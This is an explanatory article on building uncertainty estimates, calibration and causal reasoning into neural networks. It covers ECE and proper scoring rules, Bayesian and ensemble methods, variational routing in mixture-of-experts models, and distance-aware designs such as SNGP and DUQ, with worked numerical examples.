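# Building uncertainty, causal structure and self-knowledge into neural networks

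## What does it mean for a network to know what it does not know?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output such as a label or a next word. Engineers train the network by running it on many examples and adjusting the weights until its outputs are close to the correct ones. The trained network is often very accurate on inputs that resemble the examples, but on other inputs it may be badly wrong and still assign a high probability to its answer. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to make these probabilities trustworthy. Causal modelling, which developed in statistics, economics and computer science, addresses a related limitation. A network learns which things occur together, but that alone is not enough to determine what would happen if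 someone changed one of them.

Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the evolution of the concept of probability* that deep learning predicts remarkably well but leaves out both uncertainty and causal explanation. They have a point about causes, but the criticism about uncertainty goes a little too far. Nearly every network that sorts inputs into classes already outputs probabilities, so the question is how reliable those probabilities are.

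### From an input to a probability

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. Its last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's answer is "cat", and its confidence is 67%. Only the gaps between the logits matter, so 3, 2 and 1 would give the same percentages. Wide gaps give a confidence close to 100%.

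Training requires a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. Classification usually uses log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.41 if the photograph shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a fox. An algorithm repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the average loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Large language models begin their training the same way. Their classes are tokens, the words and word fragments of a vocabulary, and the correct class is the token that came next in the training text.

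### Calibration

A confidence of 67% is useful if about 67% of such answers are right. This agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency is calibration. In symbols, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it, a perfectly calibrated network satisfies P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. No test set holds enough answers at exactly 67.0% to check this directly, so researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by group size:

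ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a network gives 600 answers at 90% confidence and 468 are right, its accuracy on that group is 78%. If it gives another 400 at 60% confidence and 240 are right, its accuracy on those is 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.12 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) over all 1,000 answers is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.072. All of the error comes from overconfidence in the first group.

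The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped, and Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) warn in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the usual estimates can be strongly biased. More seriously, a network can have an ECE of zero even when its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the example, 708 of the 1,000 answers are right, so a network that gave every answer 70.8% confidence would have an ECE of zero.

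### Proper scoring rules and ranking

Statisticians use scoring rules to grade forecasts against outcomes. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) adds the stricter condition that no other forecast may do equally well. Log loss and the Brier score both meet this condition. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0. If the true probability is q and the stated one is p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q, so stating a probability above or below q gives a worse expected score. The absolute gap is not proper. Its expected value, q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, is a straight line in p, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best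 by stating 100%. Accuracy also fails the stricter condition, because it gives the same credit whether the right answer was assigned 51% or 99%.

Ranking is a separate property, usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidences give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows four measures for the 1,000 answers above, for the same answers with 78% in place of 90%, and for the network that assigns 70.8% confidence to every answer. Lower is better for all but the AUROC.

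| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.072 | 0.208 | 0.622 | 0.60 |
| 78% and 60% | 0 | 0.199 | 0.585 | 0.60 |
| 70.8% throughout | 0 | 0.207 | 0.604 | 0.50 |

The middle row is the outright best only on the two proper scores. It ties with the bottom row on ECE and with the top row on AUROC.

A model can do badly on some of these measures and much better on others. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, with a probability for each. Of the 87 that survived an audit, the model settled nine, or about 10%, against a mean stated probability of 62%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 obtained by assigning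 50% to every problem. Yet the AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.714, although this figure is rough because there were only nine successes. The model settled four of the 17 problems with a stated probability of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore have used the probabilities to decide where to start, but would have greatly overestimated the model's chance of success by taking them literally.

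### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability of 50% may reflect chance, as in a coin toss, or a lack of knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the world and remains however much data of the same kind one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could remove. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with ruler measurements of a table, which vary slightly however often one repeats them. To illustrate epistemic uncertainty, he imagines a classifier trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and one cat, which fails on many cats until someone collects more pictures of them. Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on how the data are observed. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls aleatoric uncertainty irreducible "given the observation model", and a more precise instrument than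 the ruler would reduce the variation in the measurements.

A single softmax output combines uncertainty from an ambiguous input with uncertainty from limited training data. Several networks trained separately on the same data can partly separate the two. For example, two such networks might classify a blurred picture of an animal. If each gives 50% to "cat", their agreement suggests that the picture is ambiguous. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is again 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

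Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, quantifies this. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of one bit, and a 90/10 prediction has 0.47. Researchers take the entropy of the averaged prediction as the total uncertainty and the average of the separate entropies as the aleatoric part. They count the remainder as epistemic, which is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for two 50/50 predictions and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for a 90/10 and a 10/90 prediction. In Valdenegro-Toro's comparisons, this split was unstable with small training sets. He also points out that the aleatoric part is not valid outside the range of the training data, because the network learned the noise level from those data.

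### Unfamiliar inputs

Epistemic uncertainty matters most under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of dogs may have to classify drawings of dogs, or a diagnostic model may be used during a pandemic, when a cough points to a different disease than it did before.

A network that is calibrated on old data may not be calibrated on new data. One response is out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs of a kind absent from training. A detector computes a score for each input, often the entropy of the prediction, and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. The AUROC can also evaluate a detector, and here it is the probability that an unfamiliar input scores higher than a familiar one.

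Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, then tested it on pictures of clothing, estimating uncertainty by switching off random units on each run and measuring how much the outputs varied. These estimates distinguished clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.97. Although digits and clothing look very different, some garments still had very low uncertainty and some malformed digits had high uncertainty. Detection gets harder as unfamiliar inputs become more similar to the training data, as with photographs of a dog breed that was left out of a classifier's training set.

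### Causes

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that describe how each variable depends on its causes and some noise. A small weather model might have three equations, in which air pressure depends on things outside the model, and the barometer reading and rain each depend on air pressure. An intervention sets a variable from outside and removes its equation. Pushing the barometer needle down by hand, for example, is an intervention written do(reading = low). Seeing a low reading makes rain more probable, but pushing the needle down does not, because the reading does not appear in the equation for rain.

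A network trained on barometer readings and rainfall will learn the correlation and forecast well as long as nobody interferes with the barometer. Log loss does not penalize it for relying on that correlation, and better calibration would not help. The network's P(rain | reading) may be exactly right, but someone who wants to know what an action would do needs P(rain | do(reading)), which can differ because of a common cause.

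### Self-knowledge

Calibration is a property of averages over many answers. The network that attaches 70.8% confidence to every answer is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are right. Self-knowledge also requires that a model can tell, and report, what it knows and does not know in the case at hand. Psychologists call part of this metacognitive sensitivity, the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads a user to misread the confidence score, whereas zero sensitivity makes the score uninformative.

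Sensitivity also depends on how good the model is at the task, so a model with higher sensitivity than another may only be more skilled, without having more insight into what it knows. Psychologists correct for this by dividing a measure of sensitivity by a measure of task performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this ratio, called the M-ratio. Even a model with a good M-ratio might rank its answers well only because it has learned which questions are hard for everyone, with no information about its own gaps.

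Language models raise a further doubt because, when asked how sure they are, they reply with more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. This argument has force against confidence stated in words, but less against the model's underlying probabilities, as the evidence on calibration shows.

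### Why ordinary networks fall short

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a network that minimises it should be calibrated, but Minderer and colleagues explain that this guarantee holds only at the minimum and with unlimited data. Real networks overfit or have the wrong form for the problem. Guo and colleagues had already observed the resulting miscalibration when they compared a small five-layer network of an old design with a 110-layer ResNet, a design then in wide use, on images in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Greater depth, greater width and less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) were all associated with worse calibration.

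Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by widening the gaps between logits, which pushes its confidence towards 100%. Its accuracy on new images does not justify the extra confidence. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on test data got worse, so an engineer watching only accuracy would have seen only improvement.

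Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that newer designs, especially those without convolutions (filters that slide across the image), were both accurate and well calibrated. This contradicted the belief, treated for some years as a law, that bigger and better networks are more overconfident. In one family, a 300-fold increase in pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration, which made them suspect that architecture explained the differences.

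*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the latest image models, unlike earlier ones, were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). Corrupting the photographs lowered the newer models' calibration error, but this was more luck than robustness, because corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy and so cancelled some of the underconfidence. On corrupted skin images, after further training on medical data, calibration error rose along with classification error for every design tested, as it had in earlier models.

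Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to the same question from a language model and grouped the answers by meaning. For base models, which have learned only to predict text, the share of answers in the largest group came close to the chance that its answer was right, although nobody had trained the models for this. The two no longer matched after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, a stage that turns a base model into an assistant, or when the model reasoned at length before answering. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, on average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points.

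How well the confidence a model states in words matches its accuracy varies from task to task, so calling a model calibrated means little without naming the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers to questions and was right about 82% of the time. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the same model's average confidence was within a tenth of a point of its accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer ones were not always better calibrated.

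All of these results concern inputs at least loosely related to the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from that data. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network of them divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each logit changes in proportion to the scale, at its own rate, so the gaps between logits widen without limit. For example, two classes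 with logits 2 and 1 give a confidence of 73%. At ten times the scale, the logits are roughly 20 and 10, and the confidence is 99.995%.

For almost every direction x and every ε > 0, there is a scale α such that the network, given the input αx, assigns some class a probability of at least 1 − ε. This holds as long as no linear region gives the logits of two classes identical slopes, and Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition. Dividing the logits by a constant does not help, because the gap between them grows without limit as α increases. Radial basis function networks do not have this fault. Their units respond only near stored training points, so far from those points the predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes.

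Ensembles have the same problem. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that, under similarly mild conditions, the uncertainty of ReLU classifiers settles at a fixed level as an input moves off to infinity, even with ensembles or approximate Bayesian methods. Their result covers the disagreement measure meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, which should keep rising as the input moves away.

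The theorem of Hein and colleagues does not apply directly to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without bound and pixel values are bounded. Many current architectures also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded for all inputs. The proof covers networks that predict a quantity, not a class, so applying it to softmax confidence is an inference. If the logits were bounded, confidence could not get arbitrarily close to 100%, but it could still level off at 95%. A network that stayed 95% confident at any distance from its data would be no better at flagging unfamiliar inputs than one whose confidence approached 100%.

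### Built in or added afterwards

Hein and colleagues concluded that no processing of the finished outputs will cure the failure, so the network or its training has to change. All the properties described here can be either built in or added afterwards. A property is built in if the architecture, the prior (the assumptions a model starts from) or the training objective fixes it, so that the network trains with it. It is added afterwards if someone fits it to a trained network, or reads it out of one, without changing the network. The simplest method of adding a property afterwards is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data.

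The requirement that a post hoc method leave the network as it was is strict. A popular technique runs a network many times with randomly varied weights and takes the spread of the outputs as its uncertainty. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) does not count this as post hoc, because the spread describes the averaged prediction, which generally differs from the original network's. By the same standard, the methods in *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (2026) that fit a statistical model to a frozen network's internal representations do count, however elaborate they are. *UAT-LITE* (2026) is a borderline case. It keeps a language model's pretrained weights but changes its computation by feeding uncertainty into attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the others.

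A retrofit falls between the two. Engineers add a new module to an existing model and train it there, often together with some of the old weights, so that the model's answers depend on it. This is attractive because few groups can afford to train a large model from scratch to test an idea about uncertainty. A retrofit can change how the model uses its internal representations. But if the old layers stay frozen and already discard the information that distinguishes a fox from a dog, the new module cannot detect that the input is a fox.

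## Where in a network can uncertainty be placed?

An ordinary trained network has one value for each weight, and for a given input it computes one activation for each internal unit and one output. A designer can build in uncertainty by replacing some of these values with probability distributions, or by making the output depend on how far an input lies from the training data. These options differ in how much computation they need and in the kinds of ignorance they can detect.

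### Weights

Training data rarely determine the weights of a network completely. Many different settings classify the same photographs correctly and then disagree about a new one. A Bayesian neural network therefore has a distribution over weights. It begins with a prior p(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together, and Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D into a posterior:

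p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the correct answers in the training set. The denominator p(D) is the average of this likelihood over every possible setting of the weights. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network with millions of weights.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(θ) and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log q − log p over draws from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Substituting Bayes' rule into the divergence between q and the posterior gives

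KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ | D)) = log p(D) − { E[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)) }

where E is an average over weights drawn from q. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, maximising the expression in braces minimises the divergence on the left, and p(D) never has to be computed. The expression is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term, the expected log-likelihood, rewards weights that predict the training answers well. For a classifier this is the familiar log loss with its sign reversed. The second term penalises q for moving away from the prior. The first term is a sum over training examples, so it outweighs the second as data accumulate. The distribution then narrows for weights that the data determine and stays close to the prior for the others.

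The most common version gives every weight its own independent normal distribution. The network stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, twice as many numbers as an ordinary network. Each training step draws every weight as its mean plus its standard deviation times random noise, so the usual gradient method can adjust both numbers. To make a prediction, the network draws several sets of weights and averages the resulting probabilities.

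Independence keeps the method's computation manageable, but it can give poor results. In *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, Park and Blei (2024) used the method to fit a curve to points with a gap in the middle. Its uncertainty collapsed in the gap, where it should have been high. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a large network trained this way had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.310. They suggest that the problem is partly that the method approximates the distribution of the weights, while the user cares about the spread of the predictions. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which draw weights from the posterior by a long random walk, are more accurate but slower to train, according to Yi and Bessa (2025) in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*.

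Dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, switches off random units during training. Monte Carlo dropout also switches them off at prediction time, so repeated runs on the same input give different outputs, as if they came from different networks. Mathematically, it can be treated as variational inference with a very restricted q. It needs no extra weights and only one training run, although each prediction takes many passes through the network. In Park and Blei's test on the same large network, its ECE was 0.013. However, engineers usually choose the dropout rate by hand, so the amount of noise depends on their choice as well as on what the data leave uncertain.

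Deep ensembles don't use Bayesian inference. Engineers train several networks from different random starting weights, show them the data in different orders and average their predictions. Computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 21 seconds with a single network, which comes to 105 seconds for five. It also reports how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 could flag photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.906 for one network, 0.933 for five and 0.942 for fifteen, so going from five to fifteen tripled the computation and memory but raised the AUROC by only 0.009.

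All three methods produce a set of predictions for each input, so the entropy split between ignorance and noise applies to them. The epistemic part, ignorance, is the total entropy minus the average entropy. It equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much we would expect to learn about the weights from the correct label. If one sampled network puts the probability of a tumour on a scan at 0.99 and another puts it at 0.01, the average prediction is 0.5 and the mutual information is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits. If both put it at 0.5, the average prediction is the same, but the mutual information is zero.

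Mutual information can't be used to detect a mistake that every sample shares. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained an ensemble on a toy problem in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents. The networks all separated the classes with nearly the same diagonal line, so the ensemble was uncertain along that line and confident almost everywhere else, even far from the training points. Liu, Padhy and colleagues explain in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) that ensembles mainly add uncertainty near the boundary between classes.

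### Internal units

Uncertainty can also enter the computation while the weights remain single numbers. The transformer, the standard design for language models, consists of blocks that each contain an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) leaves attention unchanged and replaces the units of the feed-forward layers with random ones.

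An ordinary unit turns its input directly into an output. A variational neuron first uses its input x and a short memory h to compute the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, the local posterior. It then draws a hidden value z from that distribution and turns z into its output y:

q(z | x, h) = N(μ, σ²),  z = μ + σε,  y = g(z)

where ε is standard normal noise and g is a learned function. Each neuron also has a local prior, p(z | h), which depends on the memory of recent values but not on the current input. The training loss is the usual log loss on the next token plus a constant β times KL(q ‖ p), summed over the neurons, plus a control term. The control term keeps the average squared mean of the hidden values near a target. If these values become too small, the random path has little influence on the output, and if they become too large, training becomes unstable. To make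 a prediction, the model runs several times and averages the probabilities.

The loss resembles the ELBO for weights, but the distributions have a different meaning. A posterior over weights narrows as data accumulate. A variational neuron draws a new z each time it runs, and the loss does not force σ to shrink as the training set grows. Ruffenach treats the mutual information between repeated runs as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. This information might instead measure noise the network has learned to add to its own computation, and the experiments do not rule this out.

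Ruffenach compared the design with an ordinary transformer of the same overall architecture on 2,000 examples of writing prompts and stories. Perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, was 198 for the variational model and 255 for the ordinary one. A perplexity of 198 is as uncertain as an even choice among 198 tokens. The variational model also had a lower ECE, 0.044 against 0.060. Its top prediction changed between runs about a third of the time.

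The calibration result did not hold in a larger test. With about 19,925 examples, the variational model still had better perplexity than the ordinary model, 105 against 119, but its ECE was worse, 0.051 against 0.035. The ordinary model's loss on held-out text began to rise after the third pass through the data, while the variational model's kept falling through the fifth and last. Some of the improvement in perplexity may therefore come from the noise reducing overfitting, which dropout also does. The comparison did not include Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble.

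In the larger run, the second and third layers also passed on noise with hardly any information in it. The divergence between local posterior and local prior was about 0.19 in the first layer but about 0.00001 in these two, where the distributions were so similar that the input had almost no effect on the values the neurons drew. The deeper layers had been somewhat more active in the 2,000-example run. The model was tiny, with three such layers, and predicted the next token correctly 24% of the time at best. The experiments therefore show that the design can be trained, but give little indication of how it would behave in a large language model.

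### The choice of experts

Many large language models contain a component that is small enough to make random without much cost. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a bank of separate feed-forward networks, the experts, takes the place of a single large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, report that every open model in the top fifty of a public leaderboard used such layers when they wrote. For a token represented by the vector u, a standard router with weights W computes

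l = uW,  p = softmax(l),  z = Top-K(p),  y = Σ zᵢ pᵢ Eᵢ(u)

The logits l score the experts. Top-K sets z to 1 for the K experts with the highest probabilities and to 0 for the others. The output y is the sum of the chosen experts' results Eᵢ(u), weighted by p. Because z is either 1 or 0, a small change in u can replace a chosen expert with an unchosen one that has a nearly equal score.

Li and Wicker developed two ways of making this choice uncertain. The first makes the logits random. A small added network reads u and produces a correction Δμ(u) and a matrix L(u), which turn the old logits into a distribution:

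l = uW + Δμ(u) + L(u)ε,  ε ~ N(0, I)

The covariance of the logits is Σ = LLᵀ, so the scores of two experts with similar specialities can rise and fall together. A simpler version treats the scores as independent. The prior is a normal distribution centred on the original logits with a variance of 1 for each, and for N experts the divergence from it is

KL = ½ (tr Σ + ‖Δμ‖² − N − log |Σ|)

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. The divergence is zero when Δμ = 0 and Σ = I, so the penalty holds the router close to the one the model already had. Training maximises the expected log-likelihood minus β times this divergence.

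At prediction time, the router draws 35 sets of logits, averages their softmax probabilities and then picks the top K experts. Picking experts separately for each draw would activate many more of them and lose the reduction in computation that mixture-of-experts layers provide. Because the router averages first, the model produces a single answer for each input rather than a spread of answers, so a user has to read the uncertainty over experts from the router, for example as tr Σ.

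The second method leaves the logits alone and learns a temperature T(u) for each token:

p = softmax(uW / T(u))

The router then draws K experts at random according to p. Raising the temperature makes the choice more even, and at low temperatures it is nearly deterministic. The loss includes a term −β log T(u), which pushes the temperature up unless accuracy suffers. This is a stand-in for minimising the divergence from a uniform prior over experts, which equals log N minus the entropy of p. This version needs the least computation because it doesn't have to average over draws. Training can be unstable, however, because the temperature may collapse.

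Li and Wicker added both routers to models that were already trained. They first fine-tuned the models on a question-answering task with small added weight matrices, then froze everything else and trained only the new router networks, in the ten layers whose choices were most sensitive to noise. Variational Routing therefore falls between building uncertainty in and adding it afterwards. The choice of layers greatly affected calibration. With the logit method on IBM's Granite model, ECE was 0.015 for the ten sensitive layers, 0.104 for the last ten and 0.242 for the first ten.

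Li and Wicker report a 38% gain in routing stability, a reduction in ECE of up to 94% and a 12% gain in AUROC for out-of-distribution detection, for less than 1% more computation. The table compares the ordinary router with the logit method that models correlations, and shows how much the improvements in stability and ECE vary between model families. ECE and the first accuracy column are for OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), and the second accuracy column is for MedMCQA (medical exam questions). The last column shows the overlap between the experts chosen with and without noise in the input, at the highest noise level tested, where 1 means the same experts.

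| Model | Experts (active) | ECE | Science accuracy | Medical accuracy | Overlap under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 40 (8) | 0.252 → 0.015 | 74.6% → 74.0% | 55.0% → 49.4% | 0.42 → 0.70 |
| Qwen | 60 (4) | 0.127 → 0.014 | 80.4% → 80.2% | 54.2% → 49.0% | 0.53 → 0.61 |
| DeepSeek | 64 (6) | 0.168 → 0.054 | 80.2% → 80.0% | 58.2% → 56.2% | 0.62 → 0.72 |

The 94% reduction is for Granite. For DeepSeek it is 68%. Accuracy barely changed on the science questions but fell by two to six percentage points on the medical ones. Dropout in the router lowered medical accuracy by about as much or more, so the loss seems to come from randomness in routing in general. Dropout also accounts for much of the calibration gain, since on Granite it reduced the ECE on science questions from 0.252 to 0.037. Li and Wicker did not compare their routers with temperature scaling of the model's final outputs,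 which takes even less computation. The version in the table adds 1.07% to the computation, and the other two add 0.67% and 0.77%.

The detection results depend on how unfamiliar the questions are. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, Granite's tr Σ distinguished medical questions from science questions with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.679 for the entropy of the ordinary router. On an easier set of science questions, it did no better than the ordinary router (0.609 against 0.612). The learned temperature alone was barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.509, although the entropy of the probabilities it produced reached 0.743. All these tests used multiple-choice questions, so they do not show whether the router's uncertainty would help identify errors in a long written answer.

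### Distance from the training data

The methods so far look for disagreement between samples. Another approach makes uncertainty grow directly with distance from the training data. Liu and colleagues justify it with a worst-case argument. A model learns nothing during training about the correct labels outside the region that its data cover, so suppose that an adversary may choose them. Under the Brier score or log loss, the forecast with the best worst-case score there is an even split over the classes. The best overall forecast is therefore a mixture:

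p(y | x) = P(x familiar) × p(y | x, familiar) + P(x unfamiliar) × uniform

The argument is deliberately pessimistic. A pickup truck may be missing from the training data but still resemble the trucks in it, and an even split then throws away useful information. But to use the formula at all, a network needs some measure of how familiar an input is, and an ordinary output layer does not provide one. Its logits grow with distance from the boundary between classes, so it assigns high confidence to an input that is far from both the boundary and the data.

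Replacing the output layer is not enough if the earlier layers already give foxes the same internal features as dogs, and nothing in the task of telling cats from dogs prevents that. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse. To avoid it, the features h(x) should satisfy a condition known as bi-Lipschitz, for some positive constants L₁ and L₂:

L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

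The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper bound prevents a tiny, meaningless change in an image from moving its features far.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP, changes both the features and the output layer. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced it, and Liu and colleagues developed it further. It starts from a residual network, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Suppose g multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most α, where α is below 1. The correction can then cancel or add at most a fraction α of that distance, so the block multiplies it by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. To keep α small, spectral normalisation is applied after every training step. It estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix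 can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen limit.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, distances could shrink to a thousandth of their original size or grow 58-fold. The theorem also requires inputs and features to have the same number of dimensions, whereas real classifiers compress their inputs. Liu and colleagues aim only to preserve distances approximately, because a very strict limit would push every block towards copying its input and limit what the network can learn.

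For the output layer, SNGP uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar values. The correlation between the values at two inputs is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), where h and h′ are their features. Near training points the data determine the function and its variance is small. Far from them the correlations vanish, so the predicted logit returns to zero and the variance rises to its maximum. An exact Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix with one row per training example, and the time needed grows with the cube of their number. SNGP instead passes the features through a layer of cosines with fixed random weights, fits an ordinary linear output on top, and approximates the posterior of the output weights with a normal distribution. The final probabilities are

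p = softmax(logits / √(1 + λ × variance))

with λ usually set to π/8. Logits of 4 and 0 give a confidence of 98% when the variance is zero and 79% when it is 20. The network needs only one pass per input, with a small overhead for the variance. On the crescents, Liu and colleagues tried spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process separately, and each left high confidence in places far from the data. Only the combination removed it.

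Deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ, is the design that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020. It updates the radial basis function network, whose units respond only near stored points. Each class c has a centroid e_c, a running average of its training examples' features, and the network measures how close a new input falls to it:

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

Here f(x) is the feature vector, W_c is a learned matrix for the class, n is the number of dimensions in the centroid, and σ sets how fast the score falls with distance. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and that score measures its certainty. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores need not add up to 1, so all of them can be close to zero when an input resembles none of the classes.

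To prevent feature collapse, DUQ penalises the network when the squared length of the gradient of its summed scores with respect to the input differs from 1. The penalty applies to values below 1 as well as above, because an upper limit alone would allow the network to ignore its input. In the test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. Without it, DUQ was a worse detector than an ordinary softmax network, which had an AUROC of 0.906. Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that they cannot fully explain why the penalty helps, since it constrains the network in only one direction at each input and features could still collapse in the others.

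DUQ is about four times as fast as an ensemble of five networks at prediction time, but the penalty makes it almost as slow to train. It has also been hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that attempts to train it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet did not converge to a model of reasonable quality, and replaces the penalty with spectral normalisation. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead uses a network whose construction guarantees both distance bounds. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) trains without centroids. According to *probly* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit, DDU trains a spectrally normalised classifier, then fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. Low density under these distributions indicates epistemic uncertainty, and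 the entropy of the softmax output indicates aleatoric uncertainty, a distinction DUQ does not make. DDU thus builds distance-preserving features into the network and adds the uncertainty estimate after training.

Every method of this kind depends on which differences between inputs count as distance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two measurements, both usually close to zero, where only the sign of the first determines the label. An input of (1, 1000) is far outside the training data. A doctor would want a warning if the second number is a blood test, but the network should ignore it if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine whether the second measurement matters, and forcing the network to respond to every change in the input may reduce accuracy.

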